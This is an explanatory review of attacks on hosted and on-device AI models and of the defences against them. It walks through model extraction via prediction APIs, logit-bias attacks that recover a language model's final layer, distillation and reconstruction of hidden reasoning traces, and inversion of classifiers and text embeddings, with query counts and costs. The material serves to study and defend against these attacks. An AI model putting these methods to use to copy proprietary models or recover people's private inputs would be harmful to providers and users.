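# Secure interfaces for AI model inference and updates: encryption and rate limiting against extraction and inversion

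## What a model interface exposes, and to whom

Most organisations lack the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to train and serve a large AI model, so the developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets others use it through an inference interface. This is a programming interface (API) that takes a client's input and returns the model's output. Other models run on phones, cars or cameras, and their developers need an update channel, often a wireless one ("over the air"), to send new weights, adapters or settings to models already in use. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

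A model's inference and update channels can both leak information. Model extraction means using a model's outputs to recover its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. Model inversion means using outputs, embeddings or updates to reconstruct training data or a user's input. Engineers often use encryption and rate limiting against both attacks, but the two controls do very different things, and how much either one helps depends on what the attacker receives through normal use of the system.

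### One request, there and back

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model service into five layers, from the supply of weights to the output that users see. Suppose a lawyer asks a question about a contract, using an assistant that the firm has built on such a service. The assistant's software combines the question with the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt) and passages from the firm's files, then sends the whole text over an encrypted connection. Anyone watching the network can't read the text, but can see where the data goes, how much is sent and when.

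The connection's encryption ends at the provider's gateway, where software decrypts the request, checks the caller's credentials, applies rate limits and content rules, and counts tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for billing. From this point on, the provider's machines hold the lawyer's question in readable form.

The serving software then schedules the request alongside other customers' requests on the same chips. To save work, it can keep intermediate results for a stretch of text and reuse them when another request opens with the same words. The second request then returns faster. This difference in speed is a side channel, which is a leak through timing, size or other behaviour rather than through the message itself. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 that found such caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the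 cache between users. One customer could in principle test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies. Providers may have changed their practice since.

For each position in its answer, a language model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The interface's designers decide how much of this material the client gets. A spam filter might return only a label ("spam") or a label with its probability ("spam, 0.93"). A language model returns text, and some interfaces add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ for the most likely tokens; *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) puts the usual maximum at 20 probabilities. Some interfaces instead return an embedding, a list of numbers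 that the model uses to represent a text or image. The choice matters a great deal to an attacker because one label out of 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits of information, whereas the full list of probabilities contains 999 independent numbers, each with several decimal places.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work through a task before giving the visible answer. Some providers hide this trace but charge for it, and it often contains more than ten times as many tokens as the answer, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. Users can still estimate the length of the hidden text from the bill and the response time.

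### One update, from developer to device

Suppose a phone maker improves a language model that runs on its handsets. Its build server produces a file of new weights, which the company signs, preferably encrypts, and sends through a distribution network. Each phone checks the signature, decrypts the file, stores it and loads the weights into memory. An observer on the network who cannot read the file still learns its size and release date. A 4-gigabyte download suggests about 2 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 8 billion at half a byte.

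On an ordinary phone, the weights must be readable to the processor before the model can run, and the owner has physical access to the device. The owner can try to copy the file from storage, read it out of memory or measure the chip while it works. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) singles out phones and small connected devices as a particular concern for this reason. Researchers have recovered a working equivalent of a small neural network from the power consumption of the microprocessor that ran it. Special hardware can make such attacks harder, but a phone is still harder to defend than a server because the attacker owns it.

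In federated learning, updates travel in the opposite direction. Devices train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. The server is then the potential attacker, since it might reconstruct a device's data from the changes it receives.

### What an extractor wants

The usual reference for the vocabulary of these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. NIST plans to revise it every year, but the March 2025 edition remains current. The taxonomy defines model extraction as an attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters. It classifies extraction as a privacy attack, a category that in this field covers a company's secrets as well as a person's. It also distinguishes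 degrees of "query access". An attacker who can adjust how the model generates text, or who receives log-probabilities, has more access than one who receives only text.

That definition focuses on the weights, but much copying doesn't involve access to them. Zhao and colleagues give a formal definition in which an attacker has a total budget of B queries for the whole campaign. The attacker sends inputs x₁ to x_N to the target model M and keeps the pairs (xᵢ, M(xᵢ)), then trains a second model M′ to minimize the total discrepancy between M′(xᵢ) and M(xᵢ), without using M's parameters.

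An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the model's exact parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why queries alone cannot achieve this for many networks. For example, a neuron that multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the rest on with a weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. A neuron with weights 4 and 1.5 gives the same output for this and every other input, so no sequence of queries can distinguish the two. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An attacker with only query access can therefore at best find a network that behaves identically to the original, while someone who copies the weight file gets the exact parameters.

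A more realistic goal is to match the original's behaviour. The strictest version of this goal is what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, where the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. A looser version is high fidelity, where fidelity is the probability that the two models give the same label on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. A high-fidelity copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, which makes it useful for reconnaissance. The attacker can study the copy at leisure to find inputs that fool it, then try them on the real service.

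Extracting a strictly equivalent model can be hard in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so with k = 10 a network only 30 neurons wide needs about 10²⁴ queries. They also prove that *testing* whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, meaning that no efficient method is believed to exist for the general case. Vassilev and colleagues summarise the paper as a proof that functionally equivalent extraction is itself NP-hard, which is broader than the theorem. These worst-case results give a provider little reassurance, since Jagielski and colleagues also recover an equivalent of an ordinary two-layer network directly from its high-precision outputs.

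The third goal is capability. An attacker who wants a cheap competitor needs a copy that does the job well, but it doesn't have to reproduce the original's errors and may even outperform it. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but doing so to someone else's model without permission is extraction. An attacker can also profit from copying a single skill, such as programming, by choosing queries that target it.

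### Two meanings of inversion

"Inversion" has a less settled meaning than "extraction". The NIST taxonomy lists it under data reconstruction and has no glossary entry for it. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an older attack on classifiers that produces a typical representative of a class, such as an image resembling those in the training set, and they note that this attack cannot directly reconstruct the training data. They use "training data extraction" for prompting a generative model until it repeats text from its training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "inversion" more broadly, for recovering sensitive information about training data from access to a trained model.

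Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, write about embedding inversion, which recovers the text that someone has just submitted. A firm might store embeddings of its documents with an outside database company, assuming that lists of numbers are unreadable, but the database company could turn them back into something close to the original text. Training data and inputs belong to different people and leak at different points, so a claim that a control "prevents inversion" means little unless it specifies which of the two the control protects.

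"Extraction" is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues count the theft of training data and system prompts as model extraction, while Vassilev and colleagues treat model extraction, training data extraction and prompt extraction as separate attacks. The narrower usage is more practical for choosing defences. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record, is relevant to the recovery of training data, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee protection against copying the model.

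### Encryption, signatures and rate limits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects data in transit and in storage, but not where a key holder decrypts it.

Plain encryption does not necessarily reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag that the recipient checks with the key, so a changed message fails the check. It can also bind the message to a context, such as a particular device and version number, so that a file meant for one phone fails the check on another.

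The developer signs a file with a private key that only the developer holds, and any device can verify the digital signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since it was signed. It does not hide the file's contents or show that the weights in it are good.

A rate limit caps requests, tokens or bytes per unit of time. A client held to 60 requests a minute can still send 86,400 in a day and about 2.6 million in a month. Capping the total requires a query budget, which the provider has to set and enforce separately.

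### Four attackers

Four parties have access to different points on these paths. The eavesdropper watches the network between client and server, or between developer and device. The paying client has an account and sends queries that are each an intended use of the interface, though together they may not be. The server operator controls the machines that run the model, and may be the model's developer, a cloud company that hosts it, or a reseller that passes requests along. The device owner has the hardware that receives the weights. One person can fill more than one of these roles.

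| Attacker | What the attacker can see | What encryption does | What rate limits do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Size, timing and destination of traffic | Hides requests, answers and weights in transit; leaves size and timing visible | Nothing, since the eavesdropper sends no queries |
| Paying client | Every answer to its own queries, plus any log-probabilities or embeddings | Nothing against extraction; protects the client's own traffic from others | Slow the collection of answers and raise its cost; extra accounts weaken them |
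| Server operator | Inputs and outputs after decryption, and usually the weights | Connection encryption ends at the server; only special hardware or computation on encrypted data keeps inputs hidden | Nothing, since the operator controls them |
| Device owner | Stored files, memory, power consumption, unlimited local queries | Protects the update on its way and in storage, until the device decrypts it | Little, since the owner may be able to remove a limit on the device |

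Confidential computing, which runs software in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read, can protect customers who distrust the server operator. Cryptographic methods that compute on hidden inputs can too. But customers have to rely on that same operator to deploy these protections. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for model services and found that customers could deploy 20 of them without the provider's help, none of which was a cryptographic or hardware mechanism.

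Encryption cannot stop a paying client from using the model's answers to extract it. Encryption normally protects a sender and recipient from an attacker between them, but in extraction through an inference interface the recipient is the attacker. The client's software decrypts each answer, and the client adds it to a training set. A longer key or a newer protocol does not prevent this, because the client is entitled to the key. More elaborate cryptographic methods can hide the input from the server and the weights from the client, but the client must still receive a result for the service to work. Vassilev and colleagues make a related point about training, where cryptography can keep data and parameters confidential throughout the process and still leave the finished model exposed to anyone who can query it.

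A provider can control how much each answer contains and how many answers a client can collect. Zhou and colleagues report that providers restricted access to log-probabilities and to a setting that let callers bias the choice of tokens, after researchers used the two together to recover part of the weights of commercial models. RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* rates extraction attacks as relatively easy where access controls or query limits are missing. Even with limits in place, Vassilev and colleagues think a motivated attacker with enough resources can get round both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Extraction is hard to stop partly because each request looks reasonable on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats the problem as traffic monitoring, since a signal too weak to notice in any single query may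 build up over a window of many.

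## Copying a model through its answers

Some extraction attacks calculate a model's parameters directly, without training. If an attacker knows the formula the model uses to compute its output, each query and its answer form an equation in the unknown parameters. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for the parameters.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple model for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). For two features:

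p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose the hidden values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries and computes ln(p / (1 − p)) for each returned probability p. This undoes the sigmoid and recovers the total inside the brackets.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Exact answer | Total | Answer to one decimal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
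| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

If the answers are exact, the first total is the bias. Subtracting it from the second total gives w₁ = 2, and subtracting it from the third gives w₂ = −1. Copying a model with d features this way takes d + 1 queries.

With answers rounded to one decimal, the attacker calculates weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of about 0.41. This copy is inexact but still useful, because its yes-or-no answers differ from the original's only for inputs between the lines x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5 and x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.5.

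The attacker can also make it more precise with more queries. As x₁ rises from 0, the rounded answer flips from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true probability is 0.65. Each query halves the interval that contains the flip, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Every flip again gives an exact equation, and three of them (not all at the same threshold) recover the model. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the only threshold is 0.5. The attacker then can't tell weights of 2 and −1 with a bias of 0.5 from weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1, but both versions give the same label for every input.

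In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues carried out such attacks on commercial services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts instead of a real victim's. On Amazon's service they copied two logistic regression models, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input tested.

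Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, have no such equation to solve. But each endpoint's confidence value depends on the training examples that reached it, so the value often identifies the endpoint. Tramèr and colleagues mapped two trees on the BigML service by varying the input and watching for new values, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand queries at the time, so mapping the larger tree would have cost at most about $20.

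Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether withholding confidence values would prevent extraction. They still extracted models that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of the input space, although some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. That increase started from a very low number, because the models were small.

### The last layer of a language model

Equation solving does not scale to a full language model. Inputs are tokens, so an attacker can't change one slightly and measure the effect, and the layers contain operations that known methods cannot handle. Zhao and colleagues consider complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. But the final step of the computation is much simpler, and in 2024 two research groups independently found that interfaces were exposing it.

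In that step the model multiplies a hidden vector h, its internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix W to get the logits:

z = W · h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h. The number of entries in h, called the hidden size, may be only a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. The 100,000 logits can then vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

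For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens, a hidden size of 1 and W = (1, 2, −1). If h is 0.5, the logits are (0.5, 1, −0.5), and if h is 3, they are (3, 6, −3). Every response is a multiple of the first one. With a hidden size of 2, every response would be a combination of any two independent ones. An attacker can therefore send different prompts, stack the lists of logits into a matrix, and track its rank, the number of independent lists. The rank stops growing when it reaches the hidden size.

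In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first checked this on open models whose dimensions they knew. Their method returned 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, and was off by at most two for the largest LLaMA model. A standard decomposition of the same stacked matrix also gives W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. This ambiguity is similar to the one Jagielski and colleagues described for rescaled neurons, and more queries of this type can't remove it.

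No commercial service they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also had a setting called logit bias, which let a caller add up to 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Developers use this setting to block or encourage particular words. The attack used it to bring unlikely tokens into view. The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference (token 0), then adds a large bias B to four others, which lifts them into the top five. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each of the four

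zᵢ − z₀ = yᵢ − y₀ − B

because the normalising term in the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Repeating this for the next four tokens, and the next, reconstructs the full list of logits up to a constant that makes no difference to the probabilities. For a vocabulary of 100,000 that takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size is cheaper, since slightly more tokens than the hidden size will do.

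With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. This took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 4 million for each babbage model, and cost $1 or $2 per model. Finding the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo took fewer than 40 million queries each and cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also extracted the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to the unavoidable ambiguity. They estimated that extracting the gpt-3.5-turbo matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

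Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the embedding size of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. Because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count, they guessed that the true value was 4,096. The reasoning is plausible, but the guess is weaker evidence than Carlini and colleagues' confirmed results.

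Knowing the final layer doesn't give an attacker a usable model. The hidden size gives a rough idea of the total number of parameters, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences beyond that. Finlayson and colleagues regarded the leak as useful to customers, because the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, which a customer could use to detect that a provider had quietly replaced or retrained the model. If the logits change while the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

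### Limits on log-probabilities and logit bias

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues disclosed it to them. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for prompt tokens.

The two papers compared several possible restrictions, and some of the obvious ones are weak. Suppose the interface returns only the top token's log-probability, and callers can do nothing except lower a token's logit by exactly 1. If the top token has a probability of 50% and another token has 10%, lowering the other token's logit raises the top token's probability to about 53.4%, and the size of that rise reveals the 10%. Carlini and colleagues built an attack on this, but it takes one query per logit rather than a quarter of a query, and its results are much less precise.

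An API that removes log-probabilities but keeps logit bias can also be attacked. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top one. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI appeared to be relying on these extra queries for protection, but they pointed out that much of the querying only has to be done once. After somebody has mapped the space of possible outputs and published it, anyone can reconstruct a new full output from about as many logits as the model's hidden size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, that reduces the number of logits needed by a factor of about 24.

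Removing logit bias stops the attack, as far as either group knew in 2024, but developers who use the setting to control what a model writes would lose it. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested letting callers forbid a list of tokens instead of adjusting the bias, or letting them use logit bias and log-probabilities but never both in one request. They were less keen on capping logit-bias queries per prompt, because the provider would have to record every user's prompts and pool the counts across accounts, and a cap tuned to the model's hidden size would reveal that size.

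Some interfaces still offer log-probabilities, but by 2026 the reasoning trace had become the more valuable part of a response. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer sent the trace as readable text. The client received the answer, at most a summary of the reasoning, and the trace in an encrypted block, although the block also had weaknesses.

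### Distillation needs only the text

None of these restrictions affects an attacker who trains on the visible answers. The copy in training, or "student", is usually an openly available model that already writes fluently. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for each token that the "teacher" wrote, given everything before it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale.

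How well distillation works depends on whether the attacker wants accuracy (correct answers) or fidelity (the same answers as the teacher). If the teacher answers three of four questions correctly, a student that repeats all four answers has perfect fidelity and 75% accuracy, while a student that answers all four correctly has perfect accuracy and 75% fidelity. Free text has no single label to compare, so researchers measure fidelity by similarity of wording, which is a looser notion than the label agreement Jagielski and colleagues defined.

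Accuracy and text similarity rank real attacks differently. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six text-only attacks, each using 1,000 queries, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as student. Plain fine-tuning on the responses averaged 61.1% accuracy over six benchmarks, with a text-similarity score of 0.337. Model Leeching, which keeps only the parsed answers, had almost the same accuracy (61.05%) but a similarity of 0.073. The two most elaborate training methods had the lowest accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include the student's score before training, so it ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much any of them improved the student.

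More queries did not reliably help either. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, accuracy stayed flat for plain fine-tuning and fell for two of the other three attacks. The student trained by plain fine-tuning also resembled its teacher much less at 10,000 queries.

### Style, ability and reconstructed reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. The results impressed human raters, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data hardly covered. The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's confident, tidy style much more than its knowledge.

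*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect with a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 46.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, before distillation and 39.8% after plain imitation of the teacher's replies to general conversations. With the same conversations, a method that trains on the student's own attempts and rewards resemblance to the teacher produced a score of 49.6%. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from the training method. However, the conversations contained little mathematics, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an attacker who chooses mathematical prompts.

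The larger change since 2023 is that teachers now write reasoning traces, which give the student thousands of tokens of intermediate steps to imitate. Providers hide these traces because students can learn much more from them than from final answers alone. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 74.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, when trained on full traces, compared with 6.1% when trained only on final answers.

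Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding them is enough. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker collects questions, reasoning traces and answers from a "surrogate", a model that shows its reasoning. A second model shortens each trace into a summary that imitates the victim's summaries. The attacker then trains an "inversion model" to produce the full trace from the question, summary and answer.
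2. The attacker sends other questions to the victim, and the inversion model writes a plausible trace for each answer and summary that comes back.
3. The attacker fine-tunes a student on the victim's answers together with these synthetic traces.

The main victim was GPT-5.4 mini, whose interface returned answers and summaries. Ten thousand queries cost $173. The researchers used DeepSeek's R1 and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it as surrogates. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench is a set of science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance examination.

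| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak model as surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |

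Panfilov and colleagues cite the rise from 68.4% to 76.0% as the gain from reconstructed reasoning. This overstates the attack's benefit, because the 68.4% comes from training on answers alone, which made the student worse than it was at the start. The gain is 4.8 points over the original student and 3.8 points over a student trained on R1's freely available traces. On JEEBench, querying GPT-5.4 mini brought no improvement over using R1's traces. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did better on MATH500 when trained on R1's traces (59.6%) than on the reconstructed ones (52.4%).

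The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence of theft, because in that setting the victim is much more capable than the attacker's other models. The reconstructed traces beat the weak model's own traces by 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench. Even so, the student ended only 2 to 3 points above where it began, and it got slightly worse at programming. Small gains are common for student models in this family, which start out strong on MATH500. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on visible traces rose from 70.1% to 73.1%.

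None of these students came close to replacing the victim, GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. But Zhang and colleagues had not reached the method's limit. In a separate test that varied the number of queries, with R1 as surrogate, the student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% after 5,000 queries to 77.6% after 10,000 and 80.8% after 15,000. Results in Liu and colleagues' benchmark stayed flat as queries increased. The difference is probably because each query in Zhang and colleagues' test returned a long worked solution to a problem of the kind being tested.

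The summaries mattered more than one would expect from their length. With R1 as surrogate and no summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, the MATH500 score was 71.8%, only slightly above that of the unmodified student. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces doesn't prevent theft. Their results support this for interfaces that return summaries, but only weakly for those that return answers alone. A provider that wants to make this attack less worthwhile could therefore start by dropping or shortening the summaries, though honest users would then learn less about how the model reached its answer.

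*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cautions that a better student doesn't prove that the attacker has recovered the teacher's reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues attacked R1, whose real traces are public, the reconstructions shared only about half their words with the originals when the surrogate was weak. The Qwen student scored slightly higher in mathematics when trained on reconstructions made with R1 as its own surrogate than when trained on the real traces (74.4% against 72.2%), perhaps because the reconstructions left out R1's dead ends. An attacker who wants capability therefore doesn't need to reproduce the hidden reasoning faithfully.

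### What each attack has to collect

The attacks need very different numbers of queries, so a rate limit would delay some far more than others. The last column assumes one account limited to 60 requests a minute.

| Attack | Response field it needs | Queries | Time at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | Confidence value | 650 to 1,485 | 11 to 25 minutes |
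| Decision tree (Tramèr and colleagues) | Confidence value | 1,150 to 4,013 | 19 to 67 minutes |
| Simple models from labels (Tramèr and colleagues) | Label | Up to 100 times as many as equation solving | Up to 100 times as long |
| Hidden size of a language model (Carlini and colleagues) | Log-probabilities, with logit bias allowed | Under 2 million (ada) to under 40 million (gpt-3.5-turbo) | Up to 23 days (ada) or 15 months (gpt-3.5-turbo) |
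| Final matrix of ada (Carlini and colleagues) | Log-probabilities, with logit bias allowed | Under 20 million | Up to 8 months |
| Plain distillation (Liu and colleagues) | Text of the answer | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Distillation with reconstructed reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer, and preferably a summary | 10,000 to 15,000 | 3 to 4 hours |

For the final-layer attack, a cap on requests would have been a much bigger obstacle than the price. Distillation at the scale of these experiments can be done in an afternoon. Serious training sets are larger. Zhang and colleagues mention a public one with 1.2 million examples, but a single account could collect that many answers in two weeks without exceeding the limit.

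## Recovering training data and private inputs

The same interfaces can leak training data and users' inputs as well as the model.

### Inverting a classifier

A face recogniser takes a photograph and returns a name with a confidence score. An attacker who knows a name can run the process backwards by searching for the image that gets the highest score for it. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, set this up as an optimisation problem. The attacker minimises

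c(x) = 1 − f(x)

where x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is the model's confidence in the chosen name. The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly replaces x with x − λ∇c(x). The gradient ∇c(x) gives the change in c for a small change in each pixel, and λ sets the size of the step.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the confidence is σ(3x₁ − 2x₂), where σ is the sigmoid function from the last section. An all-black image scores 0.5. Brightening the left pixel raises the score and brightening the right one lowers it, so the search ends at (1, 0) with a score of 0.95. The attacker now knows that this person's photographs tend to be bright on the left and dark on the right. The recovered image shows what the model learned about the whole class, and it looks like an individual only because every photograph in the class shows the same person.

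Fredrikson and colleagues attacked three neural networks trained on photographs of 40 people. With access to the weights, they reconstructed a face in 1.4 seconds for the simplest network and in about 12 and 22 minutes for the others. Crowd workers then tried to pick the person out of five photographs or say the person was absent. They were right about 75% of the time for the simplest network and less often for the other two. Guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time.

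An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and querying the model again. With 10,304 pixels and two queries per pixel, each step takes about 20,600 queries. The simplest network needed about six steps, or 115,000 queries. Another needed about 3,100 steps, or 64 million queries. The researchers estimated that attacking the two larger networks this way would take 50 to 80 days per face.

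Other inversion attacks need very few queries. The same researchers attacked decision trees trained on survey answers, assuming the attacker already knew most of a respondent's answers. The attacker tries each possible value for the missing answers and keeps the one that best fits the known result. On one survey, this took four queries per person. When the attack indicated that someone had admitted to cheating on a partner, it was right 86% of the time, but it identified only 21% of the people who had admitted it. On a second survey, about pornography, the attack took two queries, and its positive predictions were right only 39% of the time.

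### Working from labels alone

If the service returns a name without a score, most small changes to the image leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker can't measure a gradient. Label-only attacks instead use many queries to find the boundary between two classes, where the name changes.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla et al., 2022) describes an attack that queries the model at points on a sphere around a candidate image. The attack uses the returned labels to estimate the direction of the target class's centre, then moves the candidate that way. On face recognition, it outperformed an earlier attack that used confidence scores, and it came close to one with full access to the model. Confidence scores also reveal the label, so the earlier attack must have made poor use of them.

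In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) instead use the model's error rate to estimate how far records typically lie from the boundary. They convert this distance into substitute confidence scores and train a reconstruction model on them.

A third design combines extraction and inversion. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), the attacker uses the target's labels to train surrogate models, then inverts a surrogate with full access to its weights. This attack beat the best earlier label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark and also compared well on the number of queries. Anything that makes the extraction step harder therefore also protects the training data.

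Labels still make the attacker's work slower than scores of the same model would, because each answer carries less information.

### Turning an embedding back into text

Early attacks on stored embeddings recovered only an unordered set of words, according to the history in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover the text itself. Their attacker holds one embedding e and can run the same embedding model φ on any text, as its paying customers can. The attacker looks for

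x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

This is the text whose embedding is closest in direction to e, since the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when two vectors point the same way.

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. The attack, Vec2Text, instead uses one trained model to make an initial guess from e. The attacker embeds the guess, then gives a second model the guess, e, and the difference between the two embeddings. This model writes a corrected guess, and the cycle repeats. For a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, the first version had the wrong birth date and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with e. The fourth version was identical to the original.

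Morris and colleagues tested this attack on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The initial guesses were never exactly right, but fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of the passages exactly, and 92% when the attack kept several candidates at each round. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the attack recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81 tokens. Partial recovery can also do harm. On hospital notes with invented patient names, the attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

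*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial models. It used 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted exact matches, ignoring case and whitespace.

| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
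| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates don't show that inversion has become harder since 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction with one candidate each. The comparison between models is also weak because it rests on one training run per model. The high rate for health-related instructions may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a model could guess with little information from the embedding.

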